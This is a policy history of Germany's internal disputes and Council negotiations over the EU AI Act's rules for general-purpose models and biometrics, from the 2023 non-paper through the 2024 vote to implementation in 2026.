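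Aleph Alpha set out its public demands in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement of 24 October with two other AI companies and an association. The signatories complained about bureaucracy and rejected the computing threshold because they thought it had no bearing on risk and would need constant updating. The government used similar arguments. But the signatories did not oppose tiers in principle, and they accepted more regulation than the three governments later proposed. They wanted documentation and internal red-teaming for all models, plus outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards for closed ones.

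So Germany did not simply adopt what Aleph Alpha had publicly asked for. The company may have asked for something softer in private, and a joint statement is always a compromise. Bareis writes that the governments acted under pressure from both companies, but he cites no meeting or document to show it. The committee minutes don't show it either, since nobody asked the officials whom they had met. There is good evidence that the government wanted to help European developers and that their industry lobbied for lighter rules. But the claim that Aleph Alpha caused the German position remains an inference, and the August reply is some evidence against it, because the government was already using its central argument then.

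### From the non-paper to the December deal

The non-paper mattered because of the Council's voting rules. Four or more governments can block a law if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy have almost half the population, so they needed only one ally. Table.Media reported on 21 November that the Parliament had rejected the proposal and its negotiators had cancelled a meeting. Another round of talks on 27 November brought no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

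Spain then revised its compromise, and the ambassadors discussed it on 1 December. By 7 December, with the final trilogue still running, the negotiators seemed to have agreed on foundation models. The law professor Philipp Hacker told journalists that the agreement was probably based on a Spanish proposal of 28 November, according to Science Media Center (2023). The final Act speaks of "general-purpose AI models" and differs from the non-paper on most points:

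| Subject | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | None | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations |
| Duties for all models | A model card, with contents based on industry practice | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
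| Safety | Red-teaming results as a possible item on the card | For systemic-risk models: evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Oversight | A body that could check model cards | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models |
| Sanctions | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
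| Codes | Codes of conduct as the main instrument | Codes of practice that help developers show they meet their legal duties |

The threshold of 10^25 refers to the number of calculations used to train a model. Brantner told the committee on 13 December that, as far as the government knew, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were above it. She stressed that the number could change and that other criteria, such as the number of users, could also count. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold and, on the basis of such criteria, assign a model that falls below it to the upper tier. This addressed part of the objection that Aleph Alpha and Bitkom had raised.

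Brandl said at the same session that most of the non-paper had not made it into the result, but Brantner said it had made a very noticeable difference compared with the Parliament's and the Council's starting positions. She said the government had wanted codes of practice for smaller models and had never wanted to keep models out of the law. The negotiators, she said, had chosen such codes for models without systemic risk. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the Justice Ministry also credited the initiative with making this area less regulated than the Parliament had intended.

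Brantner's description does not match the non-paper that Germany had signed. The three governments had proposed codes for all foundation models, whatever their size, and had expressly opposed the two tiers that she now welcomed. She was right that the lower tier mainly requires transparency and that codes fill in the details. But a code of practice under the Act explains duties that the Commission can enforce with fines, while the non-paper's code would have replaced most such duties.

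The lighter rules for smaller models are also hard to credit to the non-paper, because the Commission and Spain had proposed tiers before the three governments wrote it. The three governments' opposition may have raised the threshold or strengthened the role of codes, but the minutes contain only the officials' own assessment and no evidence of either. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU still complained that the rules buried foundation models in bureaucracy.

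The government wanted stricter rules for open-source models, which anyone can download and change, than the negotiators had agreed. Brantner said it was critical of the exemption for these models. Habeck had discussed the benefits of openness and the security risks at the AI summit in London in early November. In the final Act, free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

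A month after the Parliament's negotiators had walked out of one meeting and cancelled another, an AfD member asked whether the ill feeling over the joint initiative had passed. Evelyn Graß, an Economy Ministry official, replied that she did not know what ill feeling the member meant.

### The rules in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Shortly before that date, companies sent a letter, reported by Sifted, asking for a two-year pause, but the Commission kept to the timetable. In July 2025 it published a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only developers of systemic-risk models need the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show compliance another way. Aleph Alpha and Mistral both signed.

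The Commission's power to fine model developers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. This delay somewhat resembles the observation period in the non-paper, except that the fines were already in the law. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not suspend the duties for models.

By then, Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build the largest models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said in September 2024 that having a European language model was not enough to sustain a business. The company turned to software that helps businesses and public authorities use AI, including models from other developers, but continued to publish smaller models of its own. Andrulis gave commercial reasons for the change, which came almost a year before the Act's rules for models took effect.

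## The Digital Ministry's resistance and the vote of 2 February 2024

Volker Wissing neither accepted nor rejected the deal when he spoke to the Bundestag's digital committee on 13 December 2023, five days after negotiators had reached it. According to the Bundestag minutes, he thought a European solution was right but did not want "us" to become the most tightly regulated market. He said his ministry would examine the written result closely and support the process constructively but not uncritically.

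Wissing worried most that the law might regulate the technology and not only its applications. He said AI changes so fast that nobody could foresee the effect of such rules. They might soon be outdated, and developers might leave Europe. He had not yet seen the details that would determine whether the deal carried this risk, and he declined to speculate because people would then accuse him of wanting to reject the compromise.

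The two lead ministries were also waiting for the text, but they sounded more content. Franziska Brantner of the Economy Ministry said the government was leaning towards a positive view and had feared worse in the preceding weeks. She thought the result on both biometrics and foundation models was very close to what Germany had asked for. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the Justice Ministry said the whole government would have to check the text, which he expected to arrive around Christmas.

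Germany stood out because its ministries disagreed about whether to accept the deal at all. Wissing's reservation in December was not unusual, and other countries were also slow to commit in January. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency from Spain, presented the final version at a technical meeting on 24 January, nine days before the ambassadors were due to vote. Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv that most governments kept their reservations at that meeting because they had not had time to analyse the text.

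### Two objections from one party

The FDP had two complaints about the deal. Wissing's was about the burden on companies, particularly those developing AI models. Mangin reported in late January, in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*, that Germany and France were both said to want to return to the subject of general-purpose AI after the December deal. Other governments asked about open-source models, exemptions and the date of entry into force, and some wanted to reduce the mandate of the planned AI Office.

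The other complaint came from Svenja Hahn, an FDP member of the European Parliament who had followed the negotiations for her liberal group, Renew. She thought the limits on facial recognition were too weak. Table.Media reported on 12 January that she found it "unspeakable" that the Spanish presidency had let the written text depart from the deal on crucial points. The change she objected to was already in the draft of 22 December, according to Biometric Update, and allowed police to use retrospective facial recognition without a court's approval. Hahn called the text an "attack on civil rights" and said it could permit uses otherwise known only from authoritarian states such as China.

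The committee minutes give some support to Hahn's account. On 13 December, before the full text existed, Meyer-Cabri told the committee that negotiators had introduced a requirement for court approval of retrospective recognition, which he called a very important barrier against loopholes. The final law lets an administrative authority give the approval instead. Meyer-Cabri had warned that he was relying on fragments, some of them oral, so his statement does not prove that Spain changed what the negotiators had agreed. The talks had lasted more than 36 hours, and the two sides may have remembered the result differently. But his statement does show that a senior official in Berlin had understood the deal as Hahn did.

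Both complaints fit a liberal party wary of state power, but Wissing wanted fewer duties for companies and Hahn wanted more for the police. This made it hard to find allies who supported both. France agreed with Wissing about AI models but had been among the governments resisting a strict ban on facial recognition. Meyer-Cabri told the committee that the French were more concerned than anyone else about losing the technology, because the Olympic Games were coming to Paris.

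The SPD and the Greens supported the compromise. Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the digital committee, had said in December that it created legal certainty. The SPD's two rapporteurs on the law had long wanted far-reaching bans on biometric surveillance, so they had reason to sympathise with Hahn, but they still wanted the law. Marvi and Zorn (2024), in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*, wrote that it would be disastrous to throw away the results of years of negotiation. The FDP was also divided, because Marco Buschmann's Justice Ministry had helped lead the negotiations that Wissing's ministry was now holding up.

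Wissing also lacked the full support of the industry he wanted to protect. In a statement on 26 January, the KI Bundesverband, an association of some 450 German AI companies, expressed astonishment at the dispute over Germany's approval (KI Bundesverband 2024). The association disliked parts of the law, especially its definition of AI. But it asked whether the law's failure might do more damage than its adoption, since the European elections and the formation of a new Commission would delay any second attempt, and conventional businesses that wanted to introduce AI products could face months of uncertainty. The association doubted that a political signal justified this delay and uncertainty. If the law passed, it wanted quick clarifications and adjustments.

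The association also doubted that the AI Act was the right place to settle Hahn's issue. It considered surveillance of public spaces a question of security policy and thought the committees responsible for security should deal with it separately.

### What Germany could block

The Council approves a law like the AI Act by qualified majority. At least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. A blocking minority must represent more than 35% of the population and include at least four governments, so that three large countries cannot block a law on their own.

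If Wissing refused to agree to the law, Germany would probably abstain, in another "German vote". Since an abstention counts like a no, he did not have to persuade the SPD and the Greens to vote against it.

In 2023 the EU had just under 450 million inhabitants. Germany had about 84 million of them (18.8%), France 68 million (15.2%), Italy 59 million (13.1%), Austria 9 million (2.0%) and Slovakia 5 million (1.2%). The table shows how the rules apply to several combinations. It includes Austria and Slovakia because both raised concerns about the text, although neither is known to have planned to vote against it.

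| Governments withholding support | Share of EU population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47% | No, because there are only three |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 49% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Austria, Slovakia | 37% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria | 30% | No |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 32% | No |

Germany and France could have blocked the act without Italy if they had found two smaller partners. Without Germany, France and Italy together had only 28% of the EU's population. Even with Austria, they would have needed a country as large as Poland or several smaller ones. Spain was large enough, but it had negotiated the deal.

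The governments could have stopped the law together without agreeing on their reasons, but they would have had trouble agreeing on a replacement. Austria was concerned about data protection, consumer law and the exceptions for law enforcement, according to Bertuzzi. This put it closer to Hahn than to Wissing or the French government. France wanted lighter rules for models and was content with the police exceptions that worried Austria.

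Blocking the law was more dangerous because the Parliament's last session was due in April. The ambassadors could in principle have voted again later, but a delay of a few weeks could have pushed the law into the next Parliament.

### Germany's yes

On 29 January, four days before the vote, the ministries still had no common position. Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported that the Chancellery had intervened, and that the SPD and the Greens were on one side and the FDP, particularly Wissing's ministry, on the other. Other countries were waiting to see what Germany would do.

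Olaf Scholz rarely settled disputes between his ministers on European questions, so his office's involvement was a sign of how serious this one had become. The agreement came the next day, which suggests that the Chancellery helped bring it about, but nobody involved has publicly said whether it arranged a meeting, gave an instruction or did something in between. Bertuzzi offered another explanation, that Wissing was isolated within the coalition and had to drop his reservations. Both explanations could be true, since Wissing would have had little reason to resist the Chancellery if he was isolated.

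On Tuesday, 30 January, four sources told Reuters that the FDP had dropped its objections, and Wissing confirmed that Germany would approve the law. He said the wrangling had ended with "an acceptable compromise" (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers, 2024, *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act*). The digital industry association Bitkom expected the announcement to end the stalemate. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, said approval could give companies the legal certainty they urgently needed, but much would depend on how authorities interpreted and applied the rules (Bitkom, 2024).

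The announcement greatly reduced the danger that the vote would be blocked, Mangin writes in *Artificial intelligence*. It also left France in a weak position. Bertuzzi reported that the French government had tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and gather enough opposition to win concessions or even defeat the deal. Belgium kept to a tight timetable and told governments to accept or reject the text as it stood.

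Italy then decided not to oppose the law either. According to Bertuzzi, it had no leading AI start-up to defend, and it wanted to avoid a public conflict while it held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important topic. The French government was also divided. The Economy Ministry was critical of the deal, but the Culture Ministry wanted protection for rightsholders and the Interior Ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police.

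On 2 February the ambassadors approved the text unanimously, so the official result did not show the German dispute. France agreed "with strict conditions" on how the EU would carry out the law, asking for a balance between transparency and trade secrets and for a review of the threshold for the most powerful models. Austria and Slovakia also added statements. The Parliament approved the law in March, and the ministers adopted it on 21 May, again unanimously, as Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reported.

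### What did the resistance achieve?

Wissing said that he had campaigned for more innovation-friendly rules and had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized companies, sparing them disproportionate requirements. He gave no details. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* cites a source who said that the text had hardly changed at the last minute. Bertuzzi's account makes this plausible, because the negotiators had already locked the articles of the law and governments could try to influence only the recitals.

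The lead ministries also said that the law took strong account of smaller companies. BMWK (2024), the Economy Ministry's statement on the vote, cites the rules on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products under supervision. Germany had proposed these rules, but they were part of the deal before Wissing began to withhold his agreement. Brantner had already reported them to the digital committee as a success on 13 December. Wissing's claim may therefore be fair of the whole negotiation, but there is no public evidence that smaller companies gained anything from the resistance in January.

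France held out three days longer than Germany and did name some results. According to Agence Europe, France obtained regular updates of the threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk, and a mention of business secrecy in a recital. The French Economy Ministry said it had changed its position because "we have been heard". The gains were modest, since the December deal already contained a procedure for updating the threshold and a recital carries less legal weight than an article.

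The one known German request concerned AI in medical devices. A spokesman for Wissing told Politico, as quoted by the IAPP, that "we asked the EU Commission to clarify" that the Act did not apply to it. Medical devices must already meet separate EU rules, so their makers feared having to satisfy two sets of requirements. Wissing seems to have had the same problem in mind when he promised on 30 January to use "the maximum scope to avoid double regulation", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024).

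The request did not succeed. The Commission would have struggled to grant it through a clarification, because an annex to the Act expressly lists the EU's medical device rules. AI systems covered by the listed rules count as high-risk if they also need an outside assessment before going on sale. Manufacturers kept asking how the two laws fitted together, and the EU could have separated them when it amended the Act in 2026. But the political agreement of 7 May 2026 kept AI-enabled medical devices within the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

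According to Bloomberg, the governing parties had reached the compromise in Berlin. It probably concerned how Germany would apply the law rather than the law itself. Wissing's promise about implementation supports this reading, as does the Economy Ministry's statement three days later, in which Robert Habeck promised to focus on innovation, legal certainty and lean structures free of red tape. The government added that it would argue for the same approach with the Commission and the other member states. If this was the bargain, Wissing gave up his opposition in return for a commitment his partners could easily make, since Habeck and Buschmann also wanted simple rules. Meyer-Cabri had told the committee in December that his ministry would aim to keep bureaucracy low.

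Even with this commitment, Wissing differed from Marvi and Zorn on how Germany should use the leeway that the Act gave member states. He wanted to use it to reduce the burden on companies, while they wanted stricter national rules on remote biometric identification and better protection at work and in social services.

Hahn's complaint brought no visible change either, and Wissing did not mention the subject in his published remarks on the compromise. In its statement of 2 February, the government instead praised the Act's "strict and limiting requirements" for remote biometric identification.

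After the Act came into force in August 2024, Wissing told the German Press Agency that he would have preferred more innovation-friendly rules, but that "a compromise is better than no regulation at all". In the same interview, published in Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing*, he asked for lean supervision by authorities that companies already knew. His preference for a compromise over no regulation contrasted with his earlier remark, quoted by the AfD to the digital committee, in which he had played down a possible failure of the law.

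### The implementing law

Germany largely followed that advice, but late. It should have named its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the government's bill in the Bundestag, and its implementing law took effect only on 29 July 2026, under a different coalition. The law makes an existing regulator, the Federal Network Agency, the main supervisor and the contact for complaints (Bundesnetzagentur 2026). It also requires the agency to advise companies and run at least one sandbox, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*. AlgorithmWatch complained that the legislators had ignored central demands from researchers and civil society.
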